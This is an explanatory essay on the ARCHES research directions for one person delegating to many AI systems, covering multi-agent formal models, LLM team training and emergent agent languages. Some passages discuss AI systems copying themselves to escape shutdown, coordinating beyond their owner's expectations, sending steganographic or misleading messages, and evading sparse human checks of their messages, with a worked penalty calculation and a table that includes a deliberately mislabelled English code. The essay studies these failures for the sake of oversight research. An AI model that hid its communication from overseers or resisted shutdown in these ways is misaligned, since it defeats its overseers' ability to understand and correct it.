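# One person overseeing many AI systems: the ARCHES research directions of 2020 and the agent teams that followed

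## What ARCHES asked for when one person relies on many AI systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), describes twenty-nine directions for AI research that might make human extinction from AI less likely. Critch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Eight of the directions concern a single person or organisation that hands work to several AI systems at once. Critch and Krueger wrote about this arrangement largely as something in the future. Later agent teams, in which one language model splits up a task and passes the pieces to others, are an example of it.

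CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020, in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, and the PDF is dated 11 June. Critch and Krueger wrote it for AI researchers at any level who already had some interest in existential safety (keeping the human species in existence) and wanted to know what technical problems it might raise. They did not argue that extinction is likely, and they did not rank their research directions. In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said he wanted people to be able to read the report whether they put the risk at 30% or at 1%.

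Most of the directions come with an analogy from human working life, a scenario in which the research would help, some existing work to build on and a note on how the research could do harm. Critch and Krueger remark that dropping every direction with a possible bad side effect would have left them with "a very empty document".

### The grid

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which humans hand a task to one or more systems. They chose the word to keep the humans responsible for what happens, and to avoid having to settle first whether an AI system has a point of view.

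ARCHES then sorts cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order, so "single/multi" delegation means one human stakeholder with several AI systems. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he started using these labels in 2018, in a course he taught at Berkeley, because his students kept switching between kinds of scenario without noticing. A "single human" can also be an institution, as long as it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. When an institution qualifies is, according to ARCHES, an open research question.

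In each case the humans need comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. In the interview Critch explained this with Alice, who delegates to Bob. Alice gets information from Bob through comprehension and gives him information through instruction. She falls back on control if the exchange goes wrong and she has to take the job away from him. Critch's everyday example of control was an email account that starts sending spam to his contacts. He would shut the account down and write to people some other way.

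The two divisions together give a grid of twelve cells, and the twenty-nine directions fall into it like this:

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one system | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| One human, many systems | 13–16 | 17–20 | none |
| Many humans, one system | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Many humans, many systems | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

ARCHES deliberately leaves this cell empty, because Critch and Krueger could name problems that one human would face in regaining control of many systems, but no research that someone could start on. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for all of them together, just as a hospital can spare one doctor for a day but not every doctor on the same day. If most agents stop and a few carry on, those few may do damage because their work was only safe while the others were working, as when a pilot takes off during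 an air traffic controllers' strike. It is also unclear what shutting down a system means if it can first copy its code to another system. ARCHES calls all this "a challenge left to the reader and future researchers".

Critch and Krueger expect there to be many powerful AI systems, mostly for economic reasons. Whoever builds one can make money by selling copies of it, and rival groups that see what it can do will want to reproduce it. They therefore predict that many systems with many owners will soon follow a single successful one, and they call this the multiplicity thesis. In the interview, Critch concluded from it that once developers can make one system do what one user wants, they have a product and will release it, leaving no more time to work out how multiple systems of this kind will interact.

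ARCHES expects the worst risks where many people and many systems are involved and no one in particular answers for the result, rather than where one person uses many systems. It treats single/multi research partly as a step toward handling that harder case, since what people learn about directing many systems for one owner should help when there are many owners.

### What counts as several systems

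Any large computer contains many processors, so the term "several AI systems" needs a definition. Critch and Krueger use it to mean AI algorithms running on physically or virtually separated computing units. Each unit has relatively high-bandwidth links among its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts through which it acts), but only relatively low-bandwidth links to the other units. Bandwidth is how much information a link can carry in a given time. Units that meet this description are "operationally separated".

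Separation is a matter of degree, and Critch and Krueger's rough definition doesn't specify how slow a link has to be. Office workers are a fair comparison, since far more goes on in one employee's head than gets into an email to a colleague. Because the separation may be virtual, two copies of the same language model on the same hardware would count as two systems if they exchanged only short written messages. There would be much less reason to count two if each copy could read the other's internal states at full speed.

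ARCHES acknowledges the appeal of treating a fleet of AI systems as one big agent and asking whether that agent does what its owner wants. It allows that this view and the many-agent view may both be useful in some situations, but argues that the one-agent view hides two problems that somebody has to solve. One is how much freedom each unit should have when its own choices may disrupt the group. The other is how to divide responsibilities among the units. Anyone who talks only about "the fleet" has assumed an answer to both. This argument seems right to me, except where the units barely interact.

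Twenty agents that each translate a different document have nothing to divide among themselves and little they could disrupt, so treating them as one translator does no harm. The two problems arise again once the agents depend on each other's work. Critch and Krueger also expected AI systems to remain separate for physical reasons. Single processors had begun to reach their speed limits, which pushes designers towards using many in parallel, and the links between processes were also reaching limits.

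### Agents, lead agents and subagents

Much of the research that Critch and Krueger cite for the many-systems case used reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something of its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions that lead to high reward become more frequent. In one of their examples, two agents learn to play the video game Pong from the raw screen images. The cooperative version is cooperative only because both agents receive the same penalty whenever the ball drops. If such agents also have a channel for sending signals, they may come to use it because signalling increases their reward, which researchers call emergent communication. There is no particular reason to expect a person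 to understand the signals.

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and so can answer written requests in writing. It becomes a language-model agent when it works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Several agents working on one person's task form an agent team. A lead agent divides the task among subagents, which each work on their part and report back. The person may see only the lead agent's final answer.

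Critch and Krueger described something close to a lead agent, though they did not have teams of language models in mind. They suggested helping a group of units that act on the world by adding a separate "coordinator" that can only exchange messages with them. They also described "subagents" that report to "superagents".

### Two ways for a group to go wrong

A group of AI systems may do harm because its members fail to coordinate. Critch and Krueger mention polluting waste and excessive use of energy or other resources as examples. Each system could do its own job properly while the waste adds up, if nobody has made any of them responsible for the total.

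The group may also coordinate better than anyone expected. ARCHES gives the example of cooperating systems that turn out to be able to bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations. An owner who found each system harmless when checking it separately would have learned little about what they could do together.

In ARCHES's terms, failed coordination can be a case of "unrecognized misalignment", and unexpected coordination can be a case of "unrecognized prepotence". A prepotent AI system is one that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and that no group of humans could stop. It is misaligned if humans could not survive the change. Critch and Krueger say that the AI of 2020 was too limited to meet these definitions, but they thought that many principles of existential safety have smaller present-day counterparts. Agents that use up a computing budget by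 repeating each other's work don't threaten humanity, but they fail in a similar way, on a scale small enough to study.

Research that helps agents coordinate reduces the first danger but may well increase the second. Critch and Krueger acknowledged this and warned against "runaway coordination schemes". They thought that ways of coordinating that leave room for a human participant might be considerably safer, but that the methods of the time did not seem well suited to including one.

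### The eight directions

- Direction 13, rigorous coordination models, is a search for a mathematical theory of how several agents can serve one goal.
- Direction 14, interpretable machine language, aims to let people understand the messages that AI systems send each other.
- Direction 15, relationship taxonomy and detection, looks for measurable ways to describe and recognise how the agents in a group relate to one another.
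- Direction 16, interpretable hierarchical reporting, would arrange AI systems like the staff of a company, with middle managers whose reports people can read.
- Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, would have systems pass questions up a hierarchy when they are unsure, with room for human oversight at each level.
- Direction 18, purpose inheritance, concerns AI systems that create further AI systems, and how to ensure that the new ones still serve the original purpose.
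- Direction 19, human-compatible ethics learning, asks whether a system could derive good conduct towards people from some basic principle such as loyalty or reciprocity.
- Direction 20, self-indication uncertainty, is about systems that allow for the possibility that they are one copy among many, or are running in a test or on a hacker's computer.

### Need, delivery and debt

We can now ask of any research direction in ARCHES whether the need for it arose, whether anyone produced what it called for, and whether those who did drew on ARCHES or the sources it named. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. For example, people might badly need readable messages and never get them, or get them from engineers who have never heard of ARCHES.

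A need has arisen when someone relies on several operationally separated systems and either runs into the problem in question or has to work to avoid it. Having many agents is not enough, as the example of the twenty translators shows. Critch and Krueger also say that instructing a group is harder than instructing each member separately, because the members can interfere with one another's work.

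Whether later work delivered what ARCHES asked for is harder to judge, because ARCHES sets no criteria for success. Critch and Krueger's descriptions of Directions 13 to 17 do suggest what they would have accepted.

For coordination models, ARCHES asked for a theory of how agents should coordinate, so a team that performs well would not be enough. Critch and Krueger review several methods for training cooperative agents and observe that none comes with a rigorous theory of how coordination ought to work. They took as their example the theory of the single rational agent, which interprets an agent's actions as pursuing the highest expected value given its beliefs. A theory for groups would also have to represent communications and norms, meaning rules for individual agents that keep the group working. To meet the request, it would have to let a designer determine in advance which ways of coordinating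 will serve the goal. Critch and Krueger hoped it would also support theorems about whether a group is safe, so a theory of performance alone would be a partial success.

Messages from AI systems need to be readable, meaning that a person can understand them, and faithful, meaning that they truly reflect what the sender did or knows. Critch and Krueger worried that training systems to satisfy human readers could produce messages that please those readers but mislead them. They also mentioned steganography, the hiding of information inside an innocent-looking message. So if agents wrote to each other in plain English, a person could understand their messages, but the messages might still not be faithful.

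ARCHES illustrates the difficulty of detecting relationships between AI systems with a story about Alice and Bob, who send out a weekly newsletter. Alice insists on seeing each issue before it goes out, and Bob thinks this is unnecessary. They may want exactly the same thing, with Alice only doubting Bob's judgement, or she may doubt his loyalty, or she may trust him completely and want other people to know that she approved the issue. The labels "cooperative" and "competitive" are too coarse to distinguish these cases. A successful method would have to separate a difference in beliefs from a difference in aims, and do so on running systems, early enough for developers to step in when a conflict or a coalition forms. Critch and Krueger would also have valued a negative result, because if relationships between very powerful systems prove too complicated to make safe, that is a reason to build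 at most one such system.

ARCHES illustrates hierarchical reporting with a chief executive who reads short summaries from a few managers and can ask for more detail or question reports from further down the chain. A summary from a lead agent is therefore only part of what the person needs. The person must also be able to trace a claim to the work behind it, and the reports must describe what happened instead of offering a plausible story. Meeting these requirements should not make the team worse at its task.

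Direction 17 calls for more human involvement than that. Critch and Krueger compare a hierarchy with people only at the top to one with people at most or all levels. They prefer the second, partly because it keeps people employed and partly because law and custom already provide ways to hold a chain of people accountable. The broad meaning of "single human" matters here, because a company can put an employee at every level, while someone working alone can't be everywhere. At most, she can have a system that lets her step in at any level and brings her the right questions. I would count that as fulfilling Direction 17 for a lone user only if the questions reach her from levels below the top.

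ARCHES warns, for both hierarchical directions, that the organisation deploying the systems may leave people out to work faster or to avoid being accountable. Critch and Krueger write that progress on Direction 16 would then mostly make the systems more capable and do little for safety. A hierarchy of agents may have the structure they described, but it does not deliver what they asked for if nobody reads the agents' reports.

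The evidence for whether ARCHES influenced later agent teams lies in citations and in what the teams' builders say about where their ideas came from. It is easy to see influence where there was none. Critch and Krueger pointed to established research, such as the formal model of agents with a shared reward that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2002, and later builders could have found it on their own. Similar vocabulary is also weak evidence, because Critch and Krueger themselves said that the idea of treating levels of a plan as separate agents was already familiar. ARCHES could also have influenced builders indirectly through *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a November 2020 essay in which Critch assessed existing research areas. He writes that his views in it came mostly from working on ARCHES. A lack of citations would not have surprised Critch or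 Krueger, since they expected people to pursue many of these directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety.

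## Formal models of a team with one goal

Direction 13 starts from the theory of a single agent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. One condition is that an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. The theorem lets an observer infer what an agent wants from what it does.

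Critch and Krueger wanted a theory of groups to cover communications and norms as well. They think messages need special treatment because designers usually intend them to change only what goes on inside the other agents, though a modeller could treat sending a message as an action like any other. Norms apply even where an agent could contribute more by ignoring them, just as we expect people to respect laws and customs even when they are convinced that breaking them would serve the greater good.

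ARCHES doesn't contain such a theory, but it names the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) as a formalism in which someone could begin to state conjectures.

### The Dec-POMDP, with an example

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues defined the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). A Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. It is partially observable if the agent can't see the whole state, and decentralised if several agents each act on their own observations. Their examples include robot football and the control of a power grid.

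Suppose a website runs on two servers, A and B, and one of them has failed. Each is equally likely to be the broken one. One agent, the inspector, can read the logs but can't restart anything, and another, the operator, can restart one server but can't read the logs.

| Element | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The members of the team | Inspector and operator |
| States | The situations the world can be in | A has failed, or B has failed |
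| Actions | What each agent can do | Inspector: send a message or stay silent. Operator: restart A or restart B |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is, given the state and everyone's actions | Restarting the broken server repairs it |
| Observations | What each agent can see | Inspector: the logs. Operator: the message, if there is one |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each agent is to see each thing | The logs and the messages are always accurate |
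| Reward | One number for the whole team | 10 for restarting the broken server, 0 for the other, minus 1 for each message |
| Horizon | The number of steps | The inspector acts, then the operator |

A local policy specifies what one agent does after every sequence of observations it might have received. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Since all agents receive the same reward, they have no conflict of interest, but coordination is difficult because they have different information.

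Without messages, the operator sees the same thing whichever server has failed. Whether it always restarts A, always restarts B or flips a coin, it is right half the time, so the team can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If the inspector always reports which server is broken, the operator is always right and the team gets 10 − 1 = 9.

The case without messages shows why utility theory for one agent does not carry over to a team. The inspector has read the logs and knows that B is broken, but it cannot tell the other agent, which restarts A. Both agents are doing the best they can with what they know. If they are treated as a single agent, that agent knows B is broken and restarts A anyway, which looks irrational or like a wish to keep the site down.

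The team can do slightly better than 9 if the inspector sends a message only when B has failed and the operator takes silence to mean that A has failed. Silence carries no penalty, so the team incurs the message penalty only half the time and expects 9.5. This works only if both agents follow the same convention. If the operator takes silence to mean B, it restarts the wrong server every time and the team expects −0.5. The opposite convention would work just as well, so the model gives the agents no basis for choosing between the two. A person reading the log would find no message half the time, even though the inspector had conveyed information every time. The reward does not depend on whether people can follow the exchange, which is one reason trained agents may invent their own codes.

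Critch and Krueger recommend the Dec-POMDP as a "ready-made framework for evaluating any architecture" in which several units pursue one objective, and it works well for this. It isn't yet an analogue of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because that theorem derives utilities from an agent's choices, whereas in a Dec-POMDP the reward is given and the problem is how to obtain it. Critch and Krueger mention variants closer to real delegation, in which the agents are unsure of the reward or of how the world works, or have limited computing power.

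### Why exact solutions do not scale

The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the horizon. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories over three steps, because it acts first before observing anything, then after one observation, then after two. A deterministic policy (one that never acts at random) chooses one of the two actions for each history, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. Over five steps there are 31 histories and 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. Adding a second agent of the same kind squares that number, giving about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies to compare.

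Counting the pairs doesn't show how hard the problem is, because a clever algorithm might not need to check them all. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer could check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and some problems in NEXP are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no algorithm can solve every case of this one in polynomial time. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as complexity theorists believe but have not proved, then the hardest cases take more than exponential time.

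The equivalent question for a single agent with a partial view is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the agent sees everything, a polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question.

The proof is easiest to follow in the shorter conference version that Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman presented in 2000. It uses a puzzle in which someone must cover a huge square board with tiles, under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same legal tiling. For instance, the agents must name the same tile if they are shown the same square. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they agree on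 a complete legal tiling in advance, so finding a perfect joint policy amounts to solving the puzzle. The puzzle is NEXP-complete, because twenty binary digits are enough to specify a board with a million squares along each side.

The 2002 paper proves that two agents face the same difficulty even when their observations together reveal the whole state, so the difficulty comes from dividing the information between them. If every agent could share everything it saw instantly and without penalty, a single planner could treat the team as one agent and would face the easier problem. This supports ARCHES's decision to define multiple systems by the slow links between them, because those links also make planning for the group harder than planning for one agent.

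These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of decentralised problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time, including problems where one agent's actions do not affect what happens to the others. But no general method will give a designer the best way for a team to coordinate. Bernstein and colleagues point out that with an unlimited horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. In practice, people train teams and accept a joint policy that works reasonably well.

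### Training together and training apart

Critch and Krueger distinguish two ways of training a team whose members will later act separately. In centralised training, one training system uses every agent's observations and actions to improve the policies. Once training is over, each agent acts only on its own observations. In decentralised training, each agent learns from its own experience, without a central training system.

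Decentralised training is difficult because each agent's partners are learning too. In the server example, an operator that has just learnt to read silence as A will fail if the inspector has meanwhile switched to the other convention, and the operator won't be able to see why. Critch and Krueger cite 2012 work by Matignon and colleagues that distinguishes five such coordination problems for independent learners.

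Centralised training avoids part of this, often by using a critic, a second learned model that estimates how much reward the team can still expect from its present position. The trainer can then judge an action by whether the outcome was better or worse than the critic predicted. The critic can use every agent's observations because the agents won't need it after training.

### Language models as the team

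*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the Dec-POMDP to language models. An observation is the prompt a model receives, and an action is its whole response. The training system can read part of the state, such as the output of a program, but not the part that belongs to the user.

Their training method, MAGRPO, does not use a critic. The team attempts the same task several times, and each joint attempt receives one score. The method subtracts the average score from each score, then makes responses from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely. If four attempts score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the adjustments are −2, 0, 0 and +2. Both agents receive the same adjustment, even if one wrote a good response and the other's response lowered the score.

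Liu and colleagues tested this on pairs of small models. In the writing tasks, two 1.7-billion-parameter models divided the work. One wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a long one, or each wrote half of an introduction to a scientific paper. In the coding task, two 3-billion-parameter models wrote a Python program together, one supplying a helper function and the other the main function that was supposed to use it. In the basic version the agents could not communicate, so the second had to predict what the first would write. The baselines were a single larger model and three untrained pairs. In one pair the models worked in parallel, in another they worked one after the other, and in the third they saw each other's drafts once.

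On the summaries, the pair of models trained with MAGRPO reached 94.5% of the possible score, compared with 36.7% for the single model, and took 2.1 seconds instead of 6.6. The higher score is weak evidence that teamwork improves summaries, because it is based on length, overlap in vocabulary and the use of transition words, not accuracy. The pair had also been trained on this score, and the single model hadn't.

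The coding results are more convincing, because the programs had to pass tests. On problems that Liu and colleagues had selected or written because they divide well, the trained pair passed 71.2% of the tests in one attempt, and a single model trained on the same task passed 66.7%. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, the single model did better, scoring 65.6% to the pair's 61.6%. The pair beat the single model on both sets when it received error reports and could try again, but the single model was not given a second attempt. Liu and colleagues also found that the pairs had learned to divide the work in different ways. In some pairs, the helper function solved the problem and the main function added a fallback in case it failed. In others, the main agent split the problem up and gave the helper part of it.

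Much of the later work comes from the same group at Northeastern University. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (2026) uses critics again, because averages over a handful of attempts are noisy and training on them takes many samples. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) then compared several methods on four kinds of task, this time including trained single models of about the same total size as the pairs. PPO, in the first row, is a common reinforcement learning method. All figures are percentages.

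| | Summaries: score | Code: tests passed | Tool calls: correct | Travel plans: common-sense rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, PPO | 94.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 73.2 |
| Pair, MAGRPO | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Pair, one shared critic | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 |
| Pair, a critic for each agent | 95.4 | 59.3 | 28.7 | 42.8 |

The pairs lose their advantage on summaries once the single model is also trained. They still lead on code and travel plans, while the single model leads on tool calls, although the pairs needed fewer calls per agent. The bottom two rows directly compare the two uses of a critic. Outside the summaries, the shared critic is far better, as expected if the main problem is that each agent is learning while its partner changes.

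### Beliefs about a partner

The closest real counterpart to the server example is in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026). In one of its tasks, one agent can read the contents of a simulated phone but not change them, and a second agent can change them but not look them up. Another task divides file system work between an explorer and an editor in the same way. The editor may move or delete a file only if the explorer found its path in an earlier turn.

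Chen and colleagues give each agent a compact running estimate of what it can't see. During training, the system practises predicting hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action, and learns from correct answers that are available only then. The agents keep using the estimate after training. This raised success on the phone tasks from 59.2% with an ordinary shared critic to 77.5%, and on the file tasks from 58.9% to 73.0%. A trained single model that did both the reading and the editing completed 66.9% of the file tasks, so splitting the job had made it harder, and only the better method made up for that. An untrained pair working in sequence completed 4.6%, compared with 53.8% for one untrained model working alone. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only 40 phone tasks and 35 file tasks, divided between training and testing.

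Other researchers have taken up the same approach. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the Dec-POMDP the typical way to formalise joint training of language-model teams. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports average gains of about 4 to 8% on coding and 9 to 18% on mathematics from a related method, and finds that training made the agents more specialised in their roles. Dividing credit for a result among the agents remains difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the usual single-model method becomes unstable if developers apply it unchanged to several agents. One proposed remedy credits each agent with the difference its presence makes, averaged over the possible combinations of teammates.

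### Safety theorems, norms and a human member

In a Dec-POMDP, a safety theorem of the kind Critch and Krueger hoped for might state that a given joint policy has at most a small probability of reaching states marked as harmful. If restarting the healthy server destroyed customers' data, we could prove that the team with reliable messages and an agreed convention never restarts it, and that the team without messages does so half the time. The complexity results don't rule out such proofs, because they concern finding the best policy, not checking a particular one.

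None of these papers proves a similar result for language models. The server proof works because we can write down both policies and everything that can happen. A language model's policy covers every text that fits into its prompt, and its environment includes users and software that nobody has modelled exactly. The results that Chen and colleagues prove concern the estimates used in training. One is that if an agent's running estimates keep everything relevant to future reward, replacing the full history with them loses nothing. Chen and colleagues assume that this condition holds and do not prove it.

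In this model, a team can also receive the maximum reward while the user is worse off. Liu and colleagues define the reward on the part of the state that the system can read, and put the user's own state in the part it cannot read.

These models cover communication somewhat better than norms. Chen and colleagues' model includes messages, but as part of an agent's action, without the special treatment that Critch and Krueger wanted. Liu and colleagues' basic coding task has no messages. The closest equivalents to norms are the rules that the experimenters impose, such as one that forbids the editor to delete a file whose path the explorer hasn't found. *History Matters* (2026) points out that MAGRPO and its successors train agents within a collaboration protocol fixed in advance. The training does not find these rules, and no theory explains which rules a team should have.

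The Dec-POMDP may be part of the reason. A designer can write a norm into it, as a penalty or a ban on some actions, but the norm adds nothing if the reward is exactly right and the agents follow the best joint policy. Norms are useful when an agent may be wrong about the goal or the facts, which makes its own judgment of the greater good unreliable. The variant with an uncertain reward would be a more natural model for studying them.

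The preference-learning method of Liu, Li and colleagues comes closest to that variant. A person or an AI system looks at two complete attempts by the team and says which is better, and the agents learn from many such comparisons. The experiments, however, used fixed scoring formulas instead of people to make the comparisons. The shared critic was the best method in the earlier comparison of methods, where the reward was known, but it did badly when the team had to learn the reward from preferences, the setting that most resembles working for a real person. It scored 23.9% on the summaries, against 86.3% for the version based on MAGRPO.

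Even with real people, this would make the human a judge of the team, whereas Critch and Krueger thought that making the human a member might improve safety. A Dec-POMDP allows this, since one of its agents could be a person whose policy is not changed by training. But Liu and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, and every team member in the experiments described here is a language model. Including a person would also be impractical, because MAGRPO's training runs for 1,500 steps or more, with several attempts at a time. Developers could use a simulated person instead, but the team would then learn to work with the simulation.

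## Languages that trained agents invented for themselves

In the server example, the inspector could send "blue" when server A has failed and "green" when server B has. Once the operator has learned which colour stands for which server, the team earns 9, the same as it would using English, so the reward does not favour English.

Direction 14 of ARCHES, interpretable machine language, is research into ways to give AI systems a reason to communicate in language people can read. Critch and Krueger compare it to business regulations that make companies keep readable, auditable records of what they tell each other. Such rules make corruption harder but don't end it, because people find ways around the official channels. They also expect readable messages to be easier to regulate. If many people could understand the messages, rival developers might find it easier to coordinate on safety.

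ARCHES suggests that techniques for explaining a single neural network might carry over to messages between networks, and it adds three proposals. One is for a person to occasionally try to understand a message and penalise the system heavily if it makes no sense, so that the sending machine has to write as if a human might be reading. Another is to train the machines to keep their language close to human language. The third is an automatic judge that gives frequent feedback on whether it can understand the machines. This could be a dialogue state tracker, an existing type of program that tracks what a person wants over the course of a conversation.

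### Learning to signal from nothing

By 2020, researchers had been training neural networks to invent their own signals for about four years. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), each agent chose at every step an action that affected the world and a message that affected only what the other agents observed. The messages came from a small fixed set and had no meaning at the start. One task was a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only by leaving a light on or off.

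Agents struggle to start communicating because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already responds to it correctly. Otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it. In reinforced inter-agent learning, the simpler of two methods, the agents must overcome this by trial and error. The other method, differentiable inter-agent learning, takes advantage of centralised training. During training, the agents send each other real numbers with some noise added, and the training system traces the receiver's errors back through the message to work out how the sender should change it. After training, the system turns each number into a 0 or a 1. Foerster and colleagues found that their methods could solve the tasks, often with elegant protocols, which the agents developed without any human reader.

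*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) describes agents that developed something more like a language. The agents moved around a simulated flat world containing coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as going to a landmark, looking at it, or getting another agent to go there, but all of them shared one reward. At each step, an agent could utter one of 20 symbols with no preset meaning, for which it incurred a small penalty.

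The agents came to use separate symbols for landmarks, actions and one another, and they combined these into messages whose meaning depended on the meanings of the parts, a property called compositionality. The symbol for "go" usually came first, since the listener could start moving before it heard where to go. If the world had only one landmark, the agents developed no word for it. Agents that couldn't speak pointed or led the way, and if they couldn't do that either, they sometimes pushed each other to the right place.

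Mordatch and Abbeel did much to bring this about by penalising large vocabularies, training the agents in many kinds of world at once and giving an extra reward when agents could predict each other's goals. They could also see every agent's position and goal, which makes it much easier to work out afterwards what a symbol refers to. Someone supervising a team of agents as it works will rarely have such complete information.

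### Why structure does not appear unaided

By 2017, several groups had reported that agents in such games developed languages people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what conditions this required. In their game, one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each attribute has four possible values, so there are 64 objects. A second agent can't see the object but has to name two of its attributes, for example its colour and shape. It may ask two one-symbol questions and receives a one-symbol answer to each. Both agents get 1 point if the second agent's guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

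Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, under increasingly tight restrictions.

| Symbols available | How the answering agent used them | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 for questions, 64 for answers | Two answers together formed a code for the whole object | 25.6% |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | Two answers together formed a code for the pair of values | 38.5% |
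| 3 for questions, 4 for answers, and no memory for the answering agent | Each answer stood for one value of the attribute in question | 74.4% |

In all three versions the agents got every training object right. With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object, sometimes with more than one code for the same object, so it had no code for a new object. The second version had exactly enough symbols for one question per attribute and one answer for each of the twelve values, as a person might choose. The agents didn't use them that way, and the meaning of an answer depended on whether it came first or second.

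Removing the answering agent's memory ended this, because the agent could no longer tell the first question from the second. Each symbol now had to mean the same thing in both rounds, and the experimenters could write out a dictionary. The test was small (the percentages fit 78 cases, or thirteen objects with six tasks each), but the differences are large. The restrictions also did not lower the agents' performance on the training objects. They probably would lower the performance of a team doing complicated work, where an agent without a memory would be of little use.

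Varied tasks do not necessarily lead agents to develop structured languages, even though structure helped so much with new objects. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that agents could describe new combinations when the set of possible inputs was large enough, but how well they did so did not correlate with how compositional their language was. A team can therefore become good at handling unfamiliar situations while its messages remain as opaque as before.

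Chaabouni and colleagues found that new learners pick up structured languages more easily, even learners built differently from the original agents. A human overseer is also a new learner. To follow the codebook in Kottur and colleagues' game, she would have to memorise 64 entries, while a language with a word for each value needs only 12 words. With ten attributes, the codebook would have about a million entries and the structured language 40 words.

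Two agents that only talk to each other never have to teach anyone else their code, which is one reason later researchers became interested in populations whose members change. In iterated learning, new agents learn the language from older agents' messages and then pass it on. They see only some of the possible messages and have to guess the rest, which favours languages with regular parts. Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, showed that this can produce compositional languages in neural networks. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, point out that studies of compositionality often keep the same agents throughout. They think this calls the results into question, because transmission between generations might matter more than the causes those studies examined.

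### Checking one message in a hundred

Agents may also have an incentive to avoid readable messages, because these tend to be longer. Suppose a message in the colour code still reduces the server team's reward by 1, but a message in English reduces it by 1.2. The team then earns 9 with colours and 8.8 with English, so training will favour the colours.

Suppose a person reads 1% of the messages and deducts a penalty *P* from the team's reward for each one she can't understand. The colour code then earns 9 − 0.01*P* on average, which falls below 8.8 only if *P* is greater than 20, twice the reward for repairing the server. In general, the penalty has to exceed the reward lost by sending a readable message instead of a coded one, divided by the share of messages she checks. It would have to exceed 2 if she checked one message in ten, and 200 if she checked one in a thousand.

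A heavy, rare penalty is also hard to learn from. A hundred messages in a row have a 37% chance of going unchecked, and then a single check cancels the reward from more than two successful repairs. The penalty is right on average, but the agents need a lot of experience to learn that average.

The table gives the expected reward for four habits the inspector might have, assuming the operator has learned the matching response. The penalty is 30.

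| What the inspector does | No checks | 1% of messages checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a colour | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Names the broken server in English | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Writes "A is broken" when B is, and the reverse | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Writes in English when B has failed, otherwise stays silent | 9.4 | 9.4 |

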